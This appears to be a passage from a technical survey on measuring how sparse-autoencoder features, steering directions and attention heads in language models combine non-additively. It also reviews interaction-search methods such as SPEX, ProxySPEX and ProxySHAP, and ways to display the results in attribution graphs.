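*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures interactions between SAE features without labelling gates. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They removed random subsets of these features from the model's activation and kept the rest of the activation unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. They then ran the rest of the model and measured the behaviour with one number, usually the difference between the logits of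 a right and a wrong answer.

An additive model predicts this number for a coalition S of retained features as

ĝ(S) = θ₀ + Σ_{i∈S} θ_i

where θ_i is a fixed contribution from feature i. The SAE Additivity Residual, SAR₁, is the share of the behaviour's variance across coalitions that the best additive model misses. A value of 0.05 means that adding up single-feature effects explains 95% of the variance. SAR₂ is the share still missing after the model gets an extra term for each pair.

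Each feature is retained or removed with equal probability, so all coalitions are equally likely. The researchers prove that SAR₁ then depends only on interaction effects averaged over all coalitions of the other features, which are the Banzhaf interaction indices. For pairs,

SAR₁ − SAR₂ = Σ_{i<j} I_B(ij)² / (16V)

where V is the variance of the behaviour. Squaring the indices removes their signs, so ANDs and ORs of the same size contribute equally. SAR₁ measures interactions in general rather than conjunctions.

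With 16 features there are 65,536 coalitions. The researchers sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted the additive model to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128.

### What an exact AND would score

The residual is easier to interpret next to the value for an exact AND. This table shows the case of two features, along with the predictions that a gradient taken with both features present would give:

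| Features retained | Actual output | Best additive model | Gradient prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1/4 | −1 |
| One | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

For an exact AND of two features, the additive model is off by 1/4 on every coalition, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The output's variance is 3/16, so SAR₁ is 1/3 and the additive model explains two-thirds of the variance.

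For an AND of k features, the output is 1 with probability 1/2^k, so its variance is (2^k − 1)/4^k. The best coefficient for a feature is the average effect of adding it. Adding it has an effect of 1 if the other k − 1 features are present and 0 otherwise, so the average is 2/2^k. A feature that is present half the time has a variance of 1/4, so each feature explains (2/2^k)² / 4 = 1/4^k of the output's variance. All k features together explain k/4^k, which gives

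SAR₁ = 1 − k/(2^k − 1)

An AND has an SAR₁ of 1/3 for two features, 4/7 for three and 11/15 for four. An OR has the same values because it is the negation of an AND of absences. An XOR of two features has an SAR₁ of 1.

The gradient's predictions are much worse. They are wrong only for the coalition with neither feature, but the mean squared error is 1/4, or 4/3 of the variance, which is worse than always predicting the average output. For an AND of three features, the gradient's mean squared error is eight times the variance, compared with 4/7 for the best additive model. A low SAR₁ means that some set of single-feature scores predicts the behaviour well, but the scores from a gradient at one point may still predict it badly.

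Additive features can hide an AND in the total. Suppose that some of the 16 features form two-way ANDs, each worth 1, and every other feature independently adds 1. Each AND has a variance of 3/16, of which the additive model misses 1/16, and each additive feature has a variance of 1/4. With m ANDs, SAR₁ is m/(64 − 5m):

| Number of ANDs | Share of features in an AND | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.017 |
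| 2 | 25% | 0.037 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.091 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.333 |

Half the features could belong to exact ANDs while the additive model still explained 91% of the variance.

A small residual can also arise without any gates, for example if each additional feature adds less as more are retained. To produce an SAR₁ of 0.037 this way, a feature would have to add about 1.6 units when four features are retained and 0.4 when twelve are. The features would then all be mild substitutes for one another, and none would form an AND.

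### Results for 57 settings

The main experiments covered six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B: copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, the repeated-names task and comparing numbers. Further layers and four smaller models brought the total to 57 settings.

The median SAR₁ was above zero in every setting. As a control, the researchers replaced the behaviour with a linear function of the activation, which should have a residual of zero. The measured residual was zero up to rounding error, so the interactions are real properties of the models' responses. At the main layer studied in each model, the medians ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, about the same as the values for one to four exact ANDs in the last table. In all three models, the residual was higher for recalling facts than for copying or agreement.

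These low values depend on the choice of layer. Residuals were usually much higher in earlier layers:

| Model and behaviour | Earliest layer tested | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, copying | 0.298 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-3 4B, copying | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| Mistral-7B, recalling facts | 0.266 | 0.055 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, recalling facts | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, copying | 0.200 | 0.256 |

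One likely reason is that features near the end of a model have fewer layers left in which to interact. A feature with no layers left would write directly to the logits and could only add to them, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. Llama is an exception, since its residual for copying rose from 0.045 at layer 21, the main layer studied, to 0.256 at layer 27.

The residual also depends on the number of features and the size of the intervention. For number comparison in Gemma-3 1B, SAR₁ rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20. Removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine cases, as expected, because a smooth function is closer to a straight line over a shorter distance.

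A model can compute many conjunctions and still have a low residual. The method starts from features that are already active, so it counts Haiku's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a single feature, regardless of how the model computed it. A dictionary with a "red triangle" feature could have a lower residual than one with separate features for "red" and "triangle", because a single feature already represents the conjunction. All 16 features are also at the same token position, so the method cannot detect an interaction between "capital" at one position and "Texas" at another.

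### SAE features and random mixtures

The researchers also tested whether SAE features are better units than arbitrary directions. They replaced the 16 features with 16 random mixtures of them that spanned the same space and had the same sum. If interactions depended only on the space and the later layers, the choice of directions would make no difference.

SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 for the features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. But the difference was sometimes tiny. For number comparison in Mistral, the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656.

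This is decent evidence that SAE features match the model's own units better than random directions do, but the comparison has a flaw. Removing an SAE feature sets its contribution to zero, whereas removing mixtures rescales all 16 features at once. When half of the mixtures are kept, the features' scaling factors average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about a third of the features end up with activations that are negative or larger than the original. These unusual activations might cause extra interactions, so some of the difference may come from the intervention.

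SAEs with accurate reconstructions did not necessarily have features whose effects added up well. A comparison of six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B measured how often the additive model wrongly predicted whether removing a group of features would raise or lower the behaviour. The rate of these errors had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with SAR₁, but only −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error.

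### What pairs add

The researchers also tested how well each model ranked the coalitions by the value of the behaviour. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.9782 for the additive model and 0.9959 for the model with pairs. Adding pairs raised the correlation in all 18 combinations.

Adding coefficients can by itself improve a fit, so the researchers also replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms. The pair terms predicted better in every combination, which is good evidence that the pairwise interactions are real.

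The improvement looks small because rank correlation can be high even when a model misses an interaction. For an exact AND of two features, the additive model's ranking still has a correlation of 0.82 with the true one. A more practical measure is the value lost by choosing the coalition that the model predicts is best. On average, this loss fell from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range between the best and worst coalitions.

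The share of the residual that pairs explained ranged from 28% for comparing numbers in Gemma to 87% for agreement in Mistral. A high share does not rule out conjunctions of three or more features. For an exact three-way AND, adding pair terms reduces the residual from 4/7 to 1/7, so pairs appear to explain 75% of the interaction even though no pair has any effect without the third feature. The shares are also imprecise, because the model with pairs has 137 coefficients to fit from only 256 coalitions.

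### Combining steering directions

Features had much less additive effects when the researchers added the features to a model instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each chosen because its feature was associated with correct answers. They tested 1,024 combinations of these directions on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The behaviour they measured was the share of questions the model answered correctly.

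The additive model left 64.24% of the variance unexplained, more than it would for an exact three-way AND. Adding pairwise terms reduced the unexplained share to 38.91% and raised the rank correlation from 0.5874 to 0.7790. Testing each direction alone and then combining the best ones could therefore easily produce a poor combination.

This 64% isn't directly comparable to the 2% to 8% for removing features. Each direction acts at a different layer, so earlier directions can change what later ones act on. Measuring accuracy also introduces a threshold, so directions whose effects simply add in the logits can look like an AND, as in the Austin example.

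The results also varied widely by subject. The additive model failed to explain 22% of the variance for engineering and 92% for chemistry. For law, adding pairs made the predictions worse, raising the residual from 0.77 to 0.93. Each subject had only 100 questions, so a few changed answers could easily have affected the fit. In a smaller version of the experiment, the overall residual was 0.26 with six directions and 0.78 with 16, so the 64% depends on how many directions are combined and how many combinations are tested.

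### Interactions between words

Another approach is to look for conjunctions between the words of a prompt. Qin and colleagues, who gave the example of "green hand", study AND and OR interactions between words. In their work, an AND interaction is the dividend of a group of words. If a few groups accounted for nearly all of the output, a short list of conjunctions would describe the model's behaviour on that prompt.

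The number of terms needed to describe a model's output depends on which types of term are allowed. An OR of ten words is a single term if ORs are allowed. Using only ANDs, it requires 1,023 terms, one for each non-empty group of the ten words, with signs that alternate with group size. If both types are allowed, the same output can be described in many ways, and the number of ANDs depends on which description the researcher chooses.

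Word interactions also do not map one-to-one onto gates. The transcoder feature with a threshold of 4 and edges of 3, 2 and 1.5 is a single unit with three nonzero dividends. Conversely, one interaction between "green" and "hand" could depend on both an attention head that combines the words and several MLP features that respond to the result.

None of these studies counts how many transcoder features act as ANDs, which would be the most useful figure for someone reading an attribution graph. Haiku's lookup features show that such features exist, but researchers chose them for close study, so they don't show how common ANDs are. Counting them would require comparing each feature's threshold with its incoming edges on many prompts, then confirming a sample of the results in the original model.

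### Why the figures cannot be combined

The numerical results measure different things:

| Parts studied | Model | What replaces an absent part | Measure | Result | Separates ANDs from ORs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges between components | GPT-2 small | Its value on an altered prompt | Share of edges labelled AND | 23% with EdgePruning on the years task | Yes |
| SAE features at one position | Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | Zero activation | Share of variance that is not additive | 2% to 8% at the main layers | No |
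| Steering directions | Llama-3.1 8B | Nothing, since the direction is not added | Share of variance that is not additive | 64% | No |

The first two results can both be true, even though one suggests that conjunctions are common and the other that they are minor. The earlier example of 16 features with two ANDs would produce figures close to both. Four of its 16 inputs, or 25%, belong to an AND, while only 3.7% of the variance is not additive. Counting edges gives every connection the same weight, whereas variance gives more weight to large effects, and most of an AND's variance counts as the separate effects of its inputs.

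The figures cannot be converted into each other, because an SAR₁ of 3.7% could also come from features whose effects gradually level off, in which case the share of inputs in an AND would be zero.

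## Finding interactions among thousands of active features

The experiments on SAE features in the previous section combined at most 20 features at a time, but a prompt has far more active features. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 per token, so a ten-token prompt has about 2,350. These form 2.76 million pairs and about 2.2 billion triples.

### The cost of testing every pair

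The most direct method is joint ablation. For 2,350 active features, measuring every pair's interaction effect on a logit, with all the other features present, takes 2,762,426 runs of the model: one with nothing removed, 2,350 with one feature removed and 2,760,075 with two removed. Measuring triples would take another 2.2 billion runs.

Computing the cross terms for every pair of features takes only 2,350 Hessian-vector products, since each product gives one feature's cross terms with all the others. But the cross terms describe the model only near its current activations, so they miss any conjunction whose threshold lies further away.

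A third option is to remove random subsets of features and fit a model with a coefficient for each feature and each pair. This averages an interaction over many contexts instead of measuring it in one. But the model has a constant, 2,350 single coefficients and 2,760,075 pair coefficients, so without further assumptions, fitting it takes at least 2,762,426 runs, the same number as joint ablation.

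The usual assumption is sparsity: nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. A Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, may then find the important ones from thousands of runs instead of millions. However, its input table still needs a column for every pair. With 10,000 runs, the table would have 27.6 billion entries, and adding triples would make it nearly 800 times larger.

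### Finding groups by decoding

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find the important groups without listing all the candidates. It describes the model's output with a Fourier transform for set functions, also called the Walsh–Hadamard transform:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S∩T|} F(T)

Here S is the set of inputs that are present. The coefficient F(T) measures how much the output depends on whether an even or odd number of T's members are present. For functions of two inputs, the coefficients are:

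| Function | Constant | F(a) | F(b) | F(ab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| OR | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| XOR | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The AND, the average and the OR have the same single coefficients, so only the pair coefficient distinguishes them. Multiplying the pair coefficient by 4 gives the interaction effects of 1, 0, −1 and −2.

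SPEX uses Fourier coefficients because small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients. Dividends can amplify such errors, and Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on dividends failed in practice for this reason. SPEX can convert its Fourier coefficients into dividends or any of the interaction indices.

The search has four steps:

1. Choose eight random sets of inputs. Start with every input masked and switch the inputs in some combination of these sets, so that an input in two of the chosen sets switches back. The 256 possible combinations give 256 masks. Run the model on each.
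2. Apply the Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. This gives 256 numbers, each of which is the sum of many groups' coefficients. Two groups share a sum if each of the eight sets contains an odd number of members of both groups or an even number of both.
3. Repeat the 256 runs after switching one more fixed set of inputs in every mask. A group's coefficient changes sign if that set contains an odd number of its members. If one large coefficient dominates a sum, its sign changes across several such sets identify the group.
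4. Do all of this for three different choices of the eight sets. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that contain it, which may leave another coefficient dominant, and decode again.

The third step identifies inputs through yes-or-no questions. Ten questions can identify one input among 1,024, because each can ask about one binary digit of the input's number. Identifying a group of up to five inputs takes about five times as many questions. SPEX takes its questions from a BCH code, a standard method for correcting errors in digital messages. For groups smaller than five, the code can also tolerate a few wrong answers.

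SPEX uses 43,008 runs for 974 to 1,992 inputs. The same formula gives 46,848 runs for 2,350 features, about 1/59 of the number joint ablation requires.

This budget is enough only if few coefficients are large. If 100 are large, each has a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum, and a 97% chance of being the only one in at least one of the three repetitions. If 1,000 are large, the chance for at least one repetition falls to 6%. More random sets help, but each additional set doubles the number of runs.

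Large conjunctions are also difficult to detect with SPEX. An AND of ten inputs has one nonzero dividend but 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each less than 0.1% of the output. Random masks that keep half the inputs would leave all ten in place once in 1,024 runs on average. SPEX is therefore much better suited to ANDs of two or three inputs.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the results predicted a sentiment classifier's output on new random masks. These are the shares of variation explained:

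| Words in the film review | One score per word (LIME) | All single words and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | Too many to fit | 0.82 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | Too many to fit | 0.71 |

SPEX was less accurate on questions about several Wikipedia articles, where the inputs were sentences and the model was Llama 3.2 3B. With 32 to 63 sentences, it explained 57% of the variation, while fitting all the pairs explained 59%. SPEX's advantage is that it works when there are too many pairs to list.

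### Trees as stand-ins for the model

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by several of SPEX's developers, reduces the number of runs by about a factor of ten. It replaces decoding with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree predicts the output by applying a series of yes-or-no tests for whether particular inputs are present. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

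ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs and computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. It then keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy of the predictions for film reviews and captioned images.

A tree represents an interaction between a and b by splitting on b only after it has split on a. But training chooses one split at a time, so the tree is likely to split on a only if a has some average effect by itself. ProxySPEX therefore assumes a hierarchy, in which the smaller groups inside an important group are usually important too. The researchers checked this by dropping one member from each important group, and on average, more than 80% of the resulting groups were also important.

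An AND meets this condition because its coefficients for a, b and ab are all the same size. High scores on the hierarchy test therefore don't show that the smaller groups have effects of their own. A single three-way AND would get a perfect score, even though no pair in it has an effect without the third input. XOR fails the condition because its coefficients for a and b are zero. In simulations with ten groups of five inputs and no effects from smaller groups, the trees performed worse.

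The main tests used 2 to 8 times n log₂ n runs for n inputs. For 100 inputs, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, while SPEX needs about 20,000. For 2,350 features, the same multiples give 53,000 to 211,000 runs, more than SPEX's formula gives. The researchers chose how many runs to use in their tests, so these budgets aren't minimum requirements, but the tenfold saving may not extend to thousands of inputs.

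ProxySHAP (Thies et al., 2026) also fits boosted trees, but computes Shapley and Banzhaf interactions directly from their leaves. A leaf applies when certain inputs are present and certain others are absent, so each leaf is a conjunction, such as "A and B without N". Two inputs can interact in the trees only if some leaf depends on both, so most pairs need no calculation.

The trees won't match the model perfectly. Because the indices are linear, the model's interaction score equals the trees' score plus the score of the difference between the model and the trees. ProxySHAP can estimate the score of that difference by sampling and add it as a correction, but this adds noise. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is far above n^(k−1), where n is the number of inputs and k is the largest group size. For 2,350 features,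 that means far more than 2,350 runs for pairs and far more than 5.5 million for triples. Without the correction, any pair that the trees missed gets a score of zero.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude, and it worked with more than 1,000 inputs. Many of the models it explained were boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP also did better on other kinds of model, including image and language models.

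### Have these methods been tried on dictionary features?

None of these three studies used dictionary features. SPEX explained outputs in terms of words, sentences and image patches. ProxySPEX also covered training images and attention heads, and ProxySHAP covered columns of data tables and parts of graphs.

In the most relevant of these experiments, Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, taking the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers at a time. They measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions after each of 5,000 random ablations, which took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. In later layers, interactions accounted for more of the variation in accuracy, especially those between heads in the same layer.

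Some of the interaction within layers may come from how the researchers removed heads. They scaled up the layer's remaining heads to compensate, so removing one head changed the size of the others' outputs. But they did this in every layer, so the scaling doesn't by itself explain why later layers had more interaction.

The pair models in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* use only 16 dictionary features per prompt. These form 120 pairs, or about one in 23,000 of the feature pairs on a ten-token prompt. The results are good evidence that pair terms can describe how such features combine, but they don't show that a search could find the right pairs among millions.

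Running time is not the main obstacle to trying SPEX. In the experiment on heads, the model took about 14 milliseconds per question. At that speed, SPEX's 46,848 runs for one prompt would take 11 minutes. Jointly ablating every pair would take 11 hours, and jointly ablating every triple would take about a year.

The bigger problem is that removing half of all active features could damage the model so badly that its outputs would be poor evidence of its normal computation. Masks that remove fewer features might help. *Behavioral Compositionality* found that pair terms still improved the ranking of combinations when each feature had a 75% chance of staying. At that rate, all five inputs to a five-feature AND would be present in 24% of masks, compared with 3% when each feature has a 50% chance of staying. But both inputs to an OR would be missing from only 6% of masks instead of 25%, so redundancy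 would be harder to detect. A tree-based method would be easier to adapt to these masks than SPEX, whose decoding depends on its own pattern of masks.

### Shortcuts in an attribution graph

No search is necessary for a feature's direct inputs, because the edges and the threshold determine every interaction. Suppose two inputs have positive edges e₁ and e₂ to a feature with preactivation h, and the other inputs stay present. The interaction effect depends on which removals silence the feature:

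| Removals that silence the feature | Interaction effect |
|---|---|
| None of them | 0 |
| Only removing both | e₁ + e₂ − h |
| Removing the first input, but not the second alone | e₂ |
| Removing either input | h |

For example, at a threshold of 0.5, the hypothetical "say Austin" feature turns off only when both "Texas" and "capital" are removed, so their interaction effect is 2.0 + 1.2 − 3.0 = 0.2, the same as in the full calculation.

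Even if all 2,350 features were inputs to one another, checking every pair of inputs to every feature would take about 6.5 billion simple calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes without running the model again.

Finding interactions that develop over several layers requires recalculating the graph. After removing some features, a researcher can recompute each later feature's sum, apply its threshold and continue to the next layer. This takes at most one multiplication per edge. Running all 46,848 of SPEX's masks would take about 130 billion multiplications, which a GPU can do in seconds. A researcher could therefore use the graph to find candidate interactions and run far fewer tests on the original model.

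The candidates would still need those tests, because the graph keeps attention and error terms fixed and omits silent features, and some of the interactions might come from the dictionary. Training a dictionary to have fewer interactions, as in *Interactions between crosscoder features*, might leave fewer candidates to test.

### What screening can miss

Discarding most features first also reduces the number of pairs. Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes. For the ten-token prompt, that would leave 235 features, or 27,495 pairs.

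Discarding inputs with small edges can remove essential ones, as happens in pruning when the target feature has a high threshold. Comparing each edge with the target feature's margin is safer, but it still misses features that act only through attention scores, since they may have no edge to the target.

A researcher could instead test every feature individually and examine pairs only among those with an effect. This fails when the members of a pair have no effect alone, and which pairs those are depends on the test. This table gives the effect of one input under three tests:

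| Test | AND | OR | XOR | 2-of-3 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it when all inputs are present | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Restore it when all inputs are absent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average effect over random masks | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

As before, ablation misses the OR and restoration misses the AND. Both miss the 2-of-3 vote, because removing one of three votes or adding one to zero doesn't change the result. Random masks detect the 2-of-3 vote but miss XOR.

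Using all three tests is safer but still not enough for some functions, such as (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which was used to test cross-layer transcoders. None of its inputs has a single effect on any of the three tests. The smallest groups with nonzero coefficients in its Fourier transform are the pairs ab and cd. SPEX could find these pairs because it doesn't need single effects, but a tree would have no good basis for splitting on any of the four inputs first.

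Grouping similar features loses less information when the groups are right. Fifty groups have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, few enough to test. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. On their acronym prompt, all three just indicate a word starting with D, so they belong together. Removing them as a group exposes any redundancy among them.

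Grouping features can hide an interaction, because the two inputs to an AND become one input if they are in the same group. A group can also have no net effect if some of its features raise the output and others lower it. Ameisen and colleagues prefer groups whose members promote one another and affect later features in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

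### Locating heads without modelling interactions

Some evidence suggests that searching for interactions is often unnecessary. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads a model needs for a particular skill. They removed random subsets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and fitted a Lasso with one coefficient per head. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects approximately add up, and it treats interactions as noise.

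They compared this with ProxySPEX on mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. Each method chose five heads to remove:

| Method | Evaluations | Heads searched | Change on word problems | Change on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient per head | 100 | 1,024 | −34.1 points | −46.1 points |
| One coefficient per head | 300 | 1,024 | −41.1 points | −61.2 points |
| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | −41.9 points | −61.2 points |

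The first-order method did about as well as ProxySPEX with fewer evaluations, while searching more than ten times as many heads. But ProxySPEX had only 500 evaluations, a tenth of what its developers used. It also had an advantage, because it searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two heads that account for most of the loss on word problems. Bair and colleagues found that removing those two heads lowered accuracy by 35 points.

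A first-order method can find the inputs to an AND because, over random masks, each input has the same average effect as an input to a sum of the same size. For the same reason, these average effects make it hard to tell how the inputs combine.

Earlier research, cited by Bair and colleagues, found that one of the two mathematics heads tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. A sum depends on both numbers, so these heads may well supply the two inputs to a conjunction. But their coefficients would look similar if each head simply made a correct answer somewhat more likely. To distinguish these possibilities, one would need to remove each head alone, then both together, and compare the correct answer's logit in each case.

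Bair and colleagues also found that the model did poorly when it kept only the heads they had identified, so these heads are necessary but not sufficient. When Butler and colleagues pruned heads from the same model, ProxySPEX, which models interactions, chose sets that preserved more accuracy on history questions than those chosen by a Lasso, a first-order method. A first-order method may therefore be enough to disable a skill but not to find a set of parts that can perform it.

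First-order methods also work on whole dictionaries. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) uses a Lasso to predict each SAE feature's activation from features in earlier layers. The method only needs model runs that record activations, without interventions. In Gemma-2 9B, a related search for features that predict a person's profession took 107 seconds, compared with 908 seconds for a method based on interventions.

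Yin and colleagues also tested a nonlinear version on 17 small models, most of them synthetic, using components instead of SAE features. It averaged 2.84 errors in identifying connections, compared with 3.16 for the linear version, but took 3.7 times as long. This supports using linear methods to find connections, though it doesn't show that the components combine linearly.

Because the method relies on observation, it can connect features that occur together but don't interact. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for words ending in "-self" with one for hunger and thirst, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the two often occurring in the same sentences. If two features always occur together, the regression may also drop one of them, even if the model's computation depends on both.

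### Displaying interactions

A list of interactions is useful only if people can understand it. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Adding terms for pairs of features would make it larger.

One option is a hyperedge, which connects several sources to one target. For example, lines from "Texas" and "capital" could meet before reaching the "say Austin" feature. This shows which inputs combine, but the diagram would become unreadable if it included every nonzero interaction.

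A label on the target is more compact. It could give the rule, such as "A and (B or C)" or "any 10 of 20", and leave the existing edges unchanged. This works well for transcoder features, because the rule follows from the edges and the threshold, but less well for a logit, whose interactions may develop over many layers.

A program should convert Fourier coefficients into dividends before displaying them, since an AND has only one nonzero dividend. It should also use a single OR term for redundant inputs.

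When too many terms remain, a summary can show how much they matter. Butler and colleagues divide the variation in accuracy into parts due to single heads, interactions within a layer, and interactions across layers. An attribution graph could include the share of the output's variation that single features explain, so that readers know when the ordinary edges are inadequate.

Interacting pairs of features also need names, and Koromilas and colleagues describe what each combination means, for example "genetic" combined with the action of modifying something. But a plausible name can make an interaction seem more certain than it is, so it helps to show the measured outputs with both inputs present, with each one alone, and with neither.

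Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow. Their altered trolley problem shows both the value of group terms and the difficulty of checking them. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, and the prompt adds that pulling it may cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". GPT-4o mini still answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two uses of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful group containing both uses along with "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

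Llama 3.2 3B was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting the whole sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This supports the finding that the sentence lowered accuracy, but testing the interaction would require removing the three words separately as well as together.
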